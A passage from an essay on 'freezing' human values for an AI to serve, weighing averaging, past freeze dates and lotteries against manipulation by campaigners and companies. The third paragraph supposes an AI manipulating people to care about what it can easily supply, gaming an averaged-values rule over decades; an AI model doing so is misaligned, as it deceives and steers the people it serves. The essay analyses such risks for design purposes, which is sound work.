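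Neither a random date nor an average protects against lasting change. A campaign that permanently moves opinion by 4 points before the year begins adds the full 4 points under both rules. Even a small permanent part can matter more than the part that fades. If a tenth of the 4-point burst never fades, that tenth adds 0.4 points and the rest adds 0.2.

Campaigners would therefore have more reason to seek lasting changes and to start early. This might improve the debate, since people seem to keep opinions longer when they have thought about them, as many Scots did after their independence campaign. The same incentive might also encourage governments to put their message into schools, where it reaches people who have heard few other views.

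Averaging also gives little protection against the AI itself if the AI is already at work during the averaging period. For example, an AI might serve the average of people's values over the previous ten years, updated each year. If it makes people care more about something easy to supply, a tenth of the average reflects the change after one year, and all of it does after ten. Averaging slows the manipulation but leaves the incentive for it, so it might not deter an AI that plans decades ahead.

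### A date in the past

If designers announced today that they were freezing human values as they stood twelve months ago, any campaign that began after the announcement would be too late to change those values.

Setting the freeze date in the past removes the incentive to campaign only if nobody expected it. Cryptocurrency farmers prepare for retroactive rewards because they have seen them before, and AI theorists have discussed value freezes in public for years. A company that took the idea seriously might start campaigning early. Suppose it would gain $8 billion from a favourable snapshot, and a campaign would raise its chance of getting one by 10 percentage points. Even if the company put the chance that the present year's values would count at only 1 per cent, the campaign would be worth $8 million to it.

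A company that did not know the freeze date would not know when to advertise, so it would do better with methods whose effects last, such as planting text on the web. Backdating the freeze by a year would not exclude articles published two years earlier.

Backdating also gives the setter even more power than a prime minister choosing an election date, who has to guess how the vote will turn out. Someone choosing among past dates can look up what people thought on each one. Suppose support for some principle varies randomly from month to month, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the past 12 months would then be about 3.3 points above the average, and the setter could choose it without persuading anyone. A rule like "exactly one year before the announcement" would not fully solve this, because the setter could delay the announcement until a year after a favourable month. A public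 lottery among all the days of the past ten years would work better.

Records from a past date would contain little about the newest subjects, and nobody could go back to collect more. A more serious problem is that backdating ignores honest changes of mind. Some Americans who turned against local data centres between March and August 2026 were probably reacting to their own electricity bills, but a freeze backdated to March would have counted only their earlier view. An older date would also count the values of people who have since died and leave out everyone born later.

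An earlier freeze date excludes more manipulation but also more learning. A freeze set just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude everything that chatbots have since persuaded people to believe. It would also exclude what people have learned from living with chatbots, including any reasons they have found to distrust them.
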